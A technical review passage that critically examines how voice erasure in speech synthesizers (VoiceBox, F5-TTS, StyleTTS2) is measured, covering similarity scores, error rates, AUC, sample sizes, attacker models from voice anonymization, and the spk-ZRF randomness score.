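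The value of −0.60 means that the output was much less like the target than a different person's voice would be. This goes further than erasure requires, and it reduced speech quality. The word error rate for the target's clips rose from 2.7 to 7.9 percent, and their naturalness, as estimated by a model on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.3 to 3.4. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes the style vector outside the region of natural voices. Such an output still depends on the target, because it moves away from that voice in particular.

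### TruS and the rebuilt methods on F5-TTS

TruS lowered the average score from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers from the training data of F5-TTS, the same drop of 0.18 as for the ten speakers outside it. These scores can't be rescaled because Lee and colleagues publish no scores for real pairs on their verifier, ECAPA-TDNN. But their table shows that 0.477 is far from the score of an unrelated voice. The sample-guided method, rebuilt on F5-TTS and tested on the same training speakers with the same verifier, scored 0.106 with a word error rate of only 3.7 percent.

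Stronger intervention doesn't seem to close this gap. When Lee and colleagues steered all layers instead of the selected ones, the score for training speakers fell only to 0.462. They also varied how many people they used to build the average speaker, and got 0.535 with 10 people, 0.477 with 30 and 0.525 with 50. They chose 30 after seeing these results, so the published 0.477 is the best of three scores on the test speakers. With 50 people, TruS would have scored slightly worse than the rebuilt teacher-guided method, which it is supposed to improve on.

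That rebuilt method scored 0.510, whereas the original scored 0.169 on VoiceBox. The use of two different verifiers may explain some of the difference, but sample-guided unlearning scored 0.106, so it is implausible that different speakers score near 0.5 on ECAPA-TDNN.

Too little training is also an unlikely explanation. On VoiceBox, the targets' score dropped within the first tenth of the 145,000 steps. Kim and colleagues also applied the method for only 10,000 steps to a VoiceBox trained on LibriTTS, and the score of ten targets fell from 0.503 to 0.184. Lee and colleagues don't state how many steps they used, but Kim, Kang and colleagues needed 29 hours for 10,000 steps on VoiceBox, also with two graphics processors. At that rate, the 430 hours spent on the rebuilt version would be about 148,000 steps, although the processors and the synthesizer were different.

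The cause may be how the two synthesizers receive text. VoiceBox gets text that a separate program has already aligned with the audio, so each slice of time is matched to a sound. F5-TTS gets a string of characters, with the clip's transcript in front of the new text, and has to infer the timing itself. A student that learns to disregard the target's clip could fail to identify where the new text begins, so the two aims of the training would conflict. The method also relies on a teacher that produces good speech in varied voices without any clip, and Lee and colleagues do not report whether F5-TTS does so. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation.

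The rebuilt version may have a more general problem. Similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.678 to 0.549, compared with 0.649 to 0.631 on VoiceBox, so the method performed worse at both of its tasks. Reimplementing a method can change its results substantially, even within one research group. With a single target on VoiceBox, similarity for retained speakers after sample-guided unlearning was 0.586 in the 2025 experiments but 0.479 in the 2026 ones. Lee and colleagues used the released code, but they had less reason to tune a competing method than their own.

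VoiceBox is thus the only synthesizer on which teacher-guided unlearning has brought similarity scores close to those of strangers, and the two studies that report this share several authors. Kim, Kang and colleagues give the same similarity scores and word error rates for the first speaker they erased with this method as the earlier one-target test does, so their figures are probably not a second confirmation.

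### Scores after later removals

The revival that Kim, Kang and colleagues found under teacher-guided unlearning did not stop with the first target. After a third request, the second target's voice had come back as well, and two common ways of limiting changes to the weights did not prevent it:

| Method | First target | Second target | Third target | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
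| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| The same, with a penalty on weight changes | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.106 | 0.580 |
| The same, changing only 30 percent of weights | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.110 | 0.548 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS without its protection of earlier directions | 0.334 | 0.397 | 0.120 | 0.546 |
| CORTIS | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.557 |

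Under teacher-guided unlearning, the first target is back at 0.90 on the rescaled measure and the second at 0.80, so the synthesizer can effectively copy both voices again. Only the latest target is still suppressed, so a provider who tested only that voice after each request would see a success every time.

Sample-guided unlearning mostly avoids the revival, but only because the synthesizer gradually loses its ability to copy any voice. The similarity score for retained speakers fell from 0.479 after one request to 0.348 after two and 0.315 after three, which is within the range for two different people.

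CORTIS kept similarity scores low for all the targets through five erasure requests. At the end, the five targets scored between 0.033 and 0.178, and retained speakers scored 0.527, or 0.77 rescaled. Protecting earlier directions seems to matter, since without it the first two targets' scores rose to 0.334 and 0.397.

Differences in training schedules may confound this comparison, however. CORTIS trained for 10,000 steps on the first request but only 1,000 on each later one, at a tenth of the learning rate (the paper's cost comparison lists 3,000 steps). The other methods trained for about 10,000 steps each time, so CORTIS had less opportunity to undo its earlier work. But penalizing weight changes also keeps the synthesizer close to its previous state, and it did not prevent the revival.

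These results all come from one order of requests and from targets who sound quite different. The five targets' average embeddings scored between −0.12 and 0.233 with each other, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a later target resembles an earlier one. The effect on retained speakers is also uncertain. CORTIS stores a fixed number of directions for each erased speaker, and after three requests the retained speakers' score was 0.568 with 20 directions, 0.476 with 30 and 0.557 with 40. The scores show no consistent trend, although storing more directions should restrict the training more. The lowest score is just above 0.46, the threshold below which Kim, Kang and colleagues consider that the synthesizer has failed to preserve a voice.

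## Error-rate thresholds and separation between groups

An average similarity score does not tell us how many of a synthesizer's outputs would pass as the target. Counting them requires a threshold, and any threshold leads to two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when recordings of two different people score above it, and a false rejection when two recordings of one person score at or below it. For a threshold θ,

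false acceptance rate = share of different-speaker pairs with s > θ

false rejection rate = share of same-speaker pairs with s ≤ θ

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two match. Suppose a verifier gives scores of 0.75, 0.68, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.30 to five pairs of recordings by the same person, and 0.35, 0.22, 0.12, 0.05 and −0.03 to five pairs by different people:

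| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 40% |

The rates match at any threshold between 0.30 and 0.35, so the EER is 20 percent.

The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than a randomly chosen score from another, with ties counting as half. The example has 25 pairs of one same-speaker score and one different-speaker score. The same-speaker score is higher in all but one pair (0.30 against 0.35), so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96.

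Evaluators can apply these ideas to an erased synthesizer in three ways, and a successful erasure looks different in each:

| Measure | How evaluators compute it | Result if erasure succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Fix a threshold on real speech, then count the outputs that score above it against the target | The same rate as for unrelated voices |
| EER on the outputs | Find a new threshold that best matches outputs to the people whose clips produced them | About 50 percent, which is chance |
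| AUC between groups | Compare the scores of retained speakers' copies with those of the targets' outputs | Close to 1 |

### Thresholds from real speech

A bank that checks callers' voices chooses its threshold by weighing the harm of admitting an impostor against that of turning away a customer. In an erasure test, a false rejection credits the developer with removing a voice that the synthesizer can still produce. At a threshold of 0.32 in the example, the verifier rejects one genuine pair in five, so it would accept 80 percent of imitations that were as good as genuine recordings. It would also accept 20 percent of completely unrelated voices. If an evaluator reported only that the verifier had rejected a fifth of the outputs, the voice would seem to have been partly erased when it had not been erased at all.

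The right threshold depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a particular bank's system will reject the outputs, evaluators should use that bank's threshold. If the claim is that the outputs resemble the target no more than a stranger's voice does, evaluators could set the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of unrelated voices exceed it, then check whether the outputs exceed it more often. They should measure this rate on synthetic speech, since noise carried over from the clip can also raise the score.

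The background rate also varies between people. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of a public competition in voice anonymization. On unprocessed recordings, its verifier had an average EER of 4.6 percent, with 8.8 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. A single threshold may be strict for one target and lenient for another, so the strangers should at least be the same sex as the target.

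Lertpetchpun and colleagues took their threshold of 0.86 from their verifier's web page, which lists it as the default. They compare average scores with this threshold but do not count how many outputs exceed it, so they report no acceptance rate.

### How many outputs a test needs

Acceptance rates near the background require large samples. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ at 5 percent significance with 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists), each group needs about

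n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scores. For an acceptance rate of 1.5 percent against a background of 1 percent, the sum in square brackets is 0.0247 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 7,700. Larger differences require far fewer:

| Acceptance rate of the outputs | Background rate | Scores needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1% | 7,700 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
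| 5% | 1% | 280 |

Evaluators can easily collect unrelated voices, so they may know the background rate almost exactly. If they do, about 3,500 outputs are enough to detect a rate of 1.5 percent. If the verifier accepts none of 300 outputs, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but outputs for the same target tend to pass or fail together. If each target contributes m outputs and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. With 100 outputs per target and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 6, which raises the requirement from 7,700 outputs to about 46,000. Adding targets therefore helps more than generating more speech for the same few people.

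A difference of half a percentage point would hardly matter to an impersonator, who would get 15 acceptances from a thousand attempts instead of 10. But it would show that the output still depends on the target.

### AUC between retained and target speakers

Lertpetchpun and colleagues introduced the AUC to voice erasure because raw similarity is hard to interpret when every verifier has its own range. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a common component in the embeddings does not affect it. They calculate how often a retained speaker's similarity score exceeds a target's. They ran the test with targets from the training data of StyleTTS2 and with targets from outside it:

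| Method | 1 training speaker | 15 training speakers | 100 training speakers | 1 outside speaker | 15 outside speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified StyleTTS2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Filter with threshold 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Filter with perfect recognition | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Teacher-guided poisoning | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
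| Teacher-guided, with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Encoder-guided poisoning | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Encoder-guided, with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Among the methods that change the weights, the best results for training speakers are 0.95 with one target, 0.77 with 15 and 0.64 with 100. For outside speakers they are 0.99 and 0.81.

The perfect filter is the natural reference point because it gives every target an unrelated voice and doesn't change anyone else's. Its AUC is about 0.9 rather than 1 because the verifier is imperfect. In about one in ten comparisons, the unrelated voice scored higher against the target's clip than a retained speaker's copy did against that speaker's own clip.

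An AUC above that of the perfect filter therefore doesn't indicate better erasure. The triplet loss reached 0.95 by making the output less like the target's voice than a stranger's voice would be. It damaged speech even more for outside speakers than for training speakers. With one outside speaker, where the AUC was 0.99, the word error rate for the target's clips rose to 9.2 percent and estimated naturalness fell from 4.35 to 2.29. With 15 outside speakers, the word error rate was 18.2 percent. Without this method, the best AUCs are 0.79, 0.77 and 0.57 for training speakers and 0.92 and 0.78 for outside speakers.

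Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline at 100 targets to crowding. When many targets occupy the same region of the embedding space, pushing the output away from one can push it towards another. But their training schedule could also have caused the decline. They trained for 60,000 steps in every experiment and used target clips for half of the examples, so a single target received the equivalent of 30,000 steps, while each of 100 targets received 300. Longer training with 100 targets would help separate the two explanations.

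### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC measures selectivity, meaning how differently the synthesizer treats targets and retained speakers, rather than how much it suppresses the target. With one training speaker as the target, the filter with the 0.86 threshold lowered the target's similarity from 0.88 to 0.63, just as far as the perfect filter did. But it also lowered similarity for retained speakers from 0.87 to 0.63, so the synthesizer copied almost nobody and the AUC was 0.50. The unmodified synthesizer, which copied everybody, had a similar AUC of 0.47.

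Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that this filter "provides little privacy benefit". By their own similarity scores, it protected the target as well as perfect recognition would have, but it failed to preserve everyone else's voice, which was the other half of the task.

A high AUC can mislead too. Suppose that, on a verifier where strangers average 0.63, the copies of retained speakers all score between 0.86 and 0.95 and the targets' outputs all score between 0.80 and 0.85. The AUC is 1, but the targets' outputs are still good imitations. To support a claim of ordinary suppression, researchers also need the AUC between the targets' outputs and unrelated voices, which should be close to 0.5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues could calculate it from the data they have, because the perfect filter already provides suitable scores for unrelated voices.

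### Training speakers and outside speakers

Methods that change the model's weights had a higher AUC for outside speakers than for training speakers in all eight comparisons between matching experiments. Lertpetchpun and colleagues take the best results as support for their hypothesis that training speakers' voices are harder to erase.

With one target, though, the comparison is between two individuals, who may differ for other reasons. The outside speaker was easier from the start, with an AUC of 0.59 on the unmodified synthesizer, compared with 0.47 for the training speaker. The comparison with 15 targets is more informative. Teacher-guided poisoning had an AUC of 0.76 for outside speakers and 0.66 for training speakers, even though the perfect filter did worse on outside speakers (0.87 against 0.91). But encoder-guided poisoning, the best method for 15 training speakers, did only slightly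 better on outside speakers (0.78 against 0.77).

The outside speakers also came from a pool of only 73 people. Using 15 of them as targets left 58 retained speakers, far fewer than in the experiments with training speakers, and a group that small may have been easier to preserve.

Other synthesizers don't show the same pattern. TruS lowered similarity equally for both groups on F5-TTS, and the one outside speaker whom Kim and colleagues tested on VoiceBox scored slightly higher than their training speakers. The hypothesis is plausible for StyleTTS2, but the evidence is too limited to assume that success on training speakers guarantees success on everyone else.

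### Why the filter rejected almost everyone

Because the filter acts on the highest score across all stored recordings, even a verifier that rarely errs in a single comparison will raise many false alarms. If each comparison has an independent probability p of a false acceptance, the probability of at least one in k comparisons is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

We can estimate k and p roughly. The VoicePrivacy plan lists 104,014 utterances by 921 speakers in one part of LibriSpeech, a collection closely related to the one in the StyleTTS2 experiments, so k is about 113 for one target. Strangers' voices averaged 0.63 in the perfect filter's output and retained speakers' copies averaged 0.87, with an AUC of 0.90. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their standard deviation is about 0.13 and p, the share of strangers' scores above 0.86, is about 4 percent. The formula then gives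 a false-alarm rate of 99 percent, which is consistent with the near-total replacement of retained speakers.

Taking the maximum over many comparisons can therefore explain the result without any gross fault in the verifier. But the comparisons are not fully independent. A clip that resembles one recording of the target probably resembles others, so the maximum grows more slowly than it would if they were independent. The estimate of p also comes from synthetic outputs, whereas the filter compares real clips. Single comparisons may therefore go wrong more than 4 percent of the time. To settle this, the researchers would need to report how often a retained clip scores above 0.86 against a single target recording.

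In either case, the operator of such a filter should choose the threshold from the distribution of each clip's highest similarity score. To falsely flag only 1 percent of clips after 113 independent comparisons, the error rate in each comparison would have to be about 0.009 percent. The operator could also compare the clip with one average embedding per target. With 100 targets, this still requires 100 comparisons, but the number doesn't grow with the number of recordings stored for each target.

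We can learn little from the experiment about how well filters could work, since it tested only one verifier, at its default threshold. The verifier that Kim, Kang and colleagues use might do much better, because its same-speaker and different-speaker scores barely overlap.

### Retrained verifiers in voice anonymization

Researchers in voice anonymization use the EER to test whether a recording still reveals who spoke it. In the VoicePrivacy competition, an attacker has several recordings by each known speaker and must decide whether an anonymized recording comes from one of those speakers. The 2024 test had 997 same-speaker comparisons and 20,653 different-speaker comparisons. The organizers recompute the threshold for each anonymizer, so shifting all the scores does not help an anonymizer. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) explains that an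 EER of 0 percent means the attacker can identify every speaker, while 50 percent means the attacker's decisions are random.

An EER well above 50 percent means that recordings of the same person tend to score lower than recordings of different people. An attacker who notices this can reverse every decision, so such an EER gives no better protection than one of 50 percent. The triplet loss creates the same weakness if it pushes each output away from its own target specifically.

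The result depends heavily on how the attacker prepares. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a doctoral thesis by Pierre Champion, distinguishes several levels of knowledge:

- An ignorant attacker does not know that anyone has altered the speech and uses an ordinary verifier.
- A lazy-informed attacker has the anonymizer and applies it to the known recordings too, so that both sides of the comparison have undergone similar changes.
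- A semi-informed attacker also retrains the verifier on anonymized speech, but doesn't know the exact settings for each recording.

A retrained verifier learns to partly undo the anonymization. In the first VoicePrivacy competition, retraining substantially lowered the EER for every anonymizer tested. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) warns that evaluation with an ordinary verifier gives "a false impression of protection".

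Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, measured the effect on one anonymizer. They compared an ordinary ECAPA-TDNN verifier with a version fine-tuned on anonymized speech from a different collection. The attacker scored each new recording either against the average embedding of the known recordings or against each of them separately, keeping the maximum. The last column shows how many same-speaker pairs the verifier accepts when it falsely accepts only 0.01 percent of different-speaker pairs:

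| Verifier and scoring | Known recordings per speaker | EER | Accepted same-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average | 200 | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, maximum | 200 | 48.0% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned, average | 200 | 36.5% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned, maximum | 200 | 20.8% | 52.8% |
| Fine-tuned, average | 30 | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned, maximum | 30 | 35.1% | 18.8% |

With 200 known recordings and maximum scoring, fine-tuning lowered the EER from 48 percent, which looks like near-perfect anonymization, to 21 percent. Maximum scoring helps here because Tsaprazlis and colleagues set the threshold using the maximum scores, whereas the filter for StyleTTS2 used a fixed default threshold.

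The two rows for 30 recordings have almost equal EERs, but maximum scoring lets the attacker identify about a hundred times as many speakers with very few false alarms. The exact ratio is uncertain because 0.01 percent of the roughly 50,000 different-speaker pairs is only five pairs. Even so, an erased synthesizer could also have a reassuring EER while producing a few unmistakable copies.

The VoicePrivacy 2024 organizers used only retrained verifiers, so their results measure how much protection remains after retraining, but not how far retraining lowers the EER. The six anonymizers they supplied as baselines had EERs between 4.5 and 34.3 percent, and the weakest was no better than unprocessed speech. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competitors' best system reached 49.5 percent. That system transcribes the speech and synthesizes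 new speech from the text, so no information about the voice passes directly to the output.

The organizers then invited teams to attack seven of the anonymizers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks produced EERs 7 to 18 percentage points lower than the standard retrained verifier did, a relative reduction of 25 to 44 percent. For six of the seven anonymizers, the winning team adapted a verifier already trained on ordinary speech, using the anonymized recordings. Four of the anonymizers had originally scored above 40 percent, and all four fell below 30 percent. An EER near 50 percent may therefore mean only that the attacker's verifier was poorly trained. The competition did not include the system that scored 49.5 percent.

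### What retraining would show about erasure

None of the three main erasure studies adapted its verifier to the synthesizer's outputs, which corresponds to the ignorant attacker in anonymization. Anonymization fails if anyone can identify the speaker by any means, whereas ordinary suppression fails if the output sounds like the target. An unadapted verifier is therefore the more relevant measure of resemblance for suppression, because the people and systems that might be deceived have not trained on an erased synthesizer's output.

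A retrained verifier would instead test whether the output still depends on whose clip the user supplied. If each target had their own stock voice, a verifier that learned the assignments could match every output to its target. The EER would then be close to 0 percent, although no listener would hear the target, so a low EER after retraining doesn't prove residual imitation. But an EER near 50 percent against several strong attackers would be good evidence that the output no longer depends on whose clip was supplied, which is the goal of teacher-guided unlearning. It would also be evidence that the voice isn't just reversibly disguised, for example by a constant shift in pitch, which an ordinary verifier may miss and a retrained one can learn to undo.

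This test would need many targets, since a verifier can't learn a general way to undo erasure from one person's outputs. VoicePrivacy trains its attacker on 921 speakers, whereas the largest StyleTTS2 experiment erased 100. TruS would be the easiest method to test, because it needs only one utterance per target and no retraining of the synthesizer.

The choice of text matters too. Kim and colleagues have the synthesizer speak the words of each target's own test recordings, so a retrained verifier might learn to recognize the text of a target's audiobook instead of their voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues avoid this by assigning texts at random from a separate collection.

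## Randomness of the output voice

Once a voice has been erased from a synthesizer, Kim and colleagues want the output voice to vary so that nobody can trace it back to the target. Similarity scores can't show whether the voice varies, because these scores compare each output only with its own clip. They therefore introduced spk-ZRF (speaker-zero retrain forgetting), a score that should be close to 1 when the output voice is random and close to 0 when it follows a pattern. In their conference slides, they also present spk-ZRF as a measure of resistance to reverse engineering, although they did not attempt such an attack.

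### How to compute the score

For every test text, the evaluators

1. have the erased synthesizer speak the text with the target's clip as the reference;
2. have the original synthesizer speak the same text without a clip, so that the voice depends on the starting noise;
3. run a speaker verifier on both outputs to get two embeddings, a and b;
4. apply the softmax function to each embedding, which turns its n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1;
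5. compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two such sets of numbers differ.

The softmax values of a are

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

and those of b, called q, follow in the same way. With m as the average of p and q, the divergence is

JSD = ½·Σ pₖ·log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½·Σ qₖ·log(qₖ/mₖ)

The published score is 1 minus the mean divergence over all test texts.

For the three-number embeddings a = (2, 1, 0) and b = (0, 1, 2), the exponentials of a are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). By symmetry, q = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), and the average is m = (0.378, 0.245, 0.378). With natural logarithms, the three terms of the first sum are 0.377, 0 and −0.129, which add up to 0.248. The second sum is the same, so the divergence is 0.248 and the score is 0.752.

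The score is based on the zero retrain forgetting metric, a measure for classifiers. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) computed that metric in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* by comparing a classifier's output with the output of a network with random weights. A classifier outputs probabilities, such as a 60 percent chance that a picture shows an aeroplane. The coordinates of a speaker embedding are not probabilities of anything, even after the softmax function is applied.

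Chundawat and colleagues considered the best score to be that of a classifier retrained without the forgotten data, rather than 1. A classifier that has forgotten Boeing aircraft should still recognize most of them as aeroplanes. If it confidently called them all mushrooms, this would reveal that someone had tampered with it. In one test, a classifier scored 0.87 on rockets before forgetting them and 0.99 afterwards, but one retrained without them scored only 0.93.

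A model retrained without the target voices is useless as a reference point for voice erasure because it can still copy them. Kim and colleagues' retrained VoiceBox therefore scored 0.846, the same as the original model. They instead treat higher scores as better for target voices, but they don't establish what score a truly random voice would get.

### Published scores

| Synthesizer | Similarity to targets | spk-ZRF, targets | spk-ZRF, retained speakers |
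|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| Retrained without the targets | 0.687 | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuned on retained speakers | 0.675 | 0.853 | 0.821 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| Selective KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.871 | 0.857 |
| Original F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.925 | 0.908 |
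| Fine-tuned on retained speakers | 0.656 | 0.924 | 0.911 |
| Sample-guided, rebuilt on F5-TTS | 0.106 | 0.959 | 0.935 |
| Teacher-guided, rebuilt on F5-TTS | 0.510 | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.929 | 0.908 (assumed) |

On VoiceBox, teacher-guided unlearning raised the score from 0.846 to 0.871, which Kim and colleagues describe as a 2.95 percent increase in randomness. The same change is a drop of about a sixth in the mean divergence, from 0.154 to 0.129.

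The difference is small but probably not due to chance. Kim and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between methods with the variation within each method. The degrees of freedom they report fit six methods with 199 outputs each, which suggests that they left out the original synthesizer. Their result (F = 808) implies that the scores of single outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.011. An average over 199 outputs is therefore accurate to about 0.001, so teacher-guided unlearning differs clearly from the retrained VoiceBox, which scored 0.846, the same as the original synthesizer.

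However, differences of this size also occur when nothing relevant has changed. Retraining VoiceBox lowered the score for retained speakers by 0.034, even though the synthesizer copied them almost as well as before. Sample-guided unlearning made the synthesizer worse at copying retained speakers but barely changed their score. Kim and colleagues' criterion is that the score for retained speakers should match the original synthesizer's, and by that criterion retraining did worse than sample-guided unlearning.

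The choice of test speakers affected the score more than either TruS or the rebuilt teacher-guided method did. The untouched F5-TTS scored 0.925 for ten speakers from its training data and 0.906 for ten from outside it, a difference of 0.019. With TruS, the outside speakers scored 0.913, so by this measure their voices were less random after suppression than the training speakers' voices were when F5-TTS was copying them.

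The spk-ZRF score also barely changes with how strongly TruS suppresses a voice. When Lee and colleagues varied the rule for selecting layers, similarity to the training speakers ranged from 0.462 to 0.567, but spk-ZRF stayed between 0.926 and 0.929. For speakers outside the training set, similarity ranged from 0.488 to 0.551 and spk-ZRF from 0.912 to 0.913.

### Dependence on the length of the embeddings

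When two embeddings differ only slightly and their softmax values are nearly even, the divergence is approximately

JSD ≈ ⅛ · (variance of aₖ − bₖ across the n dimensions)

Doubling the length of both embeddings quadruples the variance but doesn't change the cosine between them. In the worked example, the similarity score is 0.2 and spk-ZRF is 0.75. Scaling both embeddings to length 1 raises spk-ZRF to 0.94, and doubling their original length lowers it to 0.47. The similarity score stays at 0.2 in both cases.

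Kim and colleagues don't say whether they scaled their embeddings, but their published scores, between 0.81 and 0.96, must come from embeddings longer than 1. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the variance is at most 4/n and the divergence is at most about 1/(2n). With 100 dimensions, a modest number for a speaker verifier, every score would be above 0.99.

The length of the voice embedding then affects the score, although verifiers that compare voices by cosine ignore it. This length may vary with recording quality as well as the speaker. The choice of verifier matters for the same reason, so the untouched F5-TTS's higher score than every version of VoiceBox is not meaningful. Evaluators should at least state the verifier, the scaling and the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the score can range from 0 to 1, but with natural logarithms it cannot fall below 0.31.

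### What a random voice would score

A perfectly random voice would not score 1, because two independent random voices usually differ. A score of 1 requires the erased synthesizer's voice to match the clip-free voice in every pair, meaning that their embeddings have the same softmax values. To find the score that random voices get, evaluators can generate two clip-free outputs for each text from different noise and compare them.

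None of the studies reports this ceiling. If it were 0.90 for VoiceBox, teacher-guided unlearning's score of 0.871 would mean that its output voices are not fully random. If it were 0.86, the outputs for erased voices would be more similar to the clip-free outputs than the clip-free outputs are to each other, which could mean that the outputs cluster around an average voice.

A simple model shows why the scores are so close together. Let V be the average squared distance of clip-free voices from their mean. For small differences, the divergence is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the two embeddings being compared, which depends on how the synthesizer treats the targets' clips:

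| Response to the targets' clips | Average squared distance from a clip-free voice |
|---|---|
| A new random voice each time | 2V |
| A faithful copy of each target | 2V |
| Another target's voice, always the same one | 2V |
| One average voice for everybody | V |

The model assumes that the targets' voices are as varied as the clip-free voices and have the same mean. Complete failure to erase the voices then gets the same score as perfect randomness. A synthesizer that always gives the first target the second target's voice, the second the third's, and so on also gets this score, even though anyone who knew the order could trace every output to its target.

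The average voice gets the highest score, even though it is the most consistent response possible. Suppose the clip-free voices are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), each half the time. A synthesizer that picks one of them at random matches the clip-free output in half the comparisons and has a divergence of 0.248 in the others, so it scores 0.876. A synthesizer that always produces the midpoint, (1, 1, 1), scores 0.931. More generally, because the divergence is convex, a fixed response whose softmax values are the average of the random ones never scores lower than the random response.

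This matters for the highest published score, 0.959, which the rebuilt sample-guided method achieved on F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues conclude that the resulting synthesizer generates random voices for both target and retained speakers, since its similarity score for retained speakers was only 0.290. But the original F5-TTS had a mean divergence of 0.075, and under the simple model, using a single average voice would halve that divergence and give a score of about 0.96. The result is therefore just as compatible with a synthesizer that gives nearly everyone the same voice.

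Teacher-guided unlearning has a further advantage on this measure because the frozen original synthesizer, run without a clip, supplies both the training goal and the voices in the test. A method that substituted a random retained speaker could be equally unpredictable but score lower if those speakers differed from the voices VoiceBox makes up.

Kim and colleagues defend spk-ZRF because it exposed failures that low similarity scores can hide. Their best example is selective KL divergence, which had a low similarity score but also the lowest spk-ZRF, 0.810. They infer that the synthesizer was responding consistently to the targets. The low spk-ZRF did reveal a real failure, but so did the word error rate. It also doesn't establish consistency, because this method produced noise, which is far from any clip-free voice whether or not the noise is the same each time. At most, spk-ZRF shows that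 an output differs from ordinary clip-free speech.

### Spread among repeated outputs

A more direct test of randomness is to keep the clip and the text fixed, generate many outputs from different starting noise, and measure how much the voices differ. If the voices are random, the average cosine distance between pairs of outputs (1 minus their average similarity score) should be about the same as when the original synthesizer runs without a clip. If the synthesizer always uses the same stock voice, the distance would be close to zero. Kim, Kang and colleagues already generate three outputs for every text but don't compare them with each other.

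Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026), in *VoxTubeS*, use two measures of spread to study anonymized speech. They rebuilt a collection of 1.29 million utterances by 1,511 speakers in seven different ways, each intended to hide who was speaking, and averaged the embeddings for every speaker. The first measure is the mean cosine distance between these averages. The second is the effective rank, which estimates in how many directions the voices vary. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j, and pⱼ is its share of the total, then

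effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ·log pⱼ)

Variance divided equally between two directions gives an effective rank of 2, and a division of 90 to 10 percent gives 1.4.

One of their methods runs a text-to-speech model with negative guidance, which pushes the output away from the voice in the clip. Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi also tested whether they could still match speakers to their anonymized speech. They averaged 30 anonymized utterances per speaker and looked for the closest match among the original voices of 1,000 people, where guessing would succeed 0.1 percent of the time:

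| Version | Correct matches | Mean cosine distance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 100% | 0.928 | 97.3 |
| Transformed speaker embeddings, with consistency training | 2.5% | 0.673 | 36.3 |
| Mixture of four other speakers | 17.5% | 0.257 | 16.5 |
| Negative guidance of −0.5 | 14.3% | 0.427 | 8.0 |
| Negative guidance of −0.75 | 3.8% | 0.333 | 4.8 |
| Negative guidance of −1 | 1.0% | 0.280 | 2.9 |

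The strongest negative guidance hid speakers best, but it reduced the variety of voices to about three effective directions. The version with transformed embeddings produced much more varied voices that were nearly as hard to match. When Zhang and colleagues mixed other speakers' voices, the verifier rated the resulting voices as similar to one another, but they were the easiest to trace. Variety therefore indicates little about whether someone can trace a voice to its source.

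Evaluators should measure the spread among an erased synthesizer's outputs separately for each target, where a wide spread is desirable. If the output doesn't depend on the clip, though, every target's average should approach the same point as the number of outputs grows, so averages that remain far apart are a sign of failure.

Another option is the Fréchet distance, which compares both the centre and the spread of two groups. In one dimension, for groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

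(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

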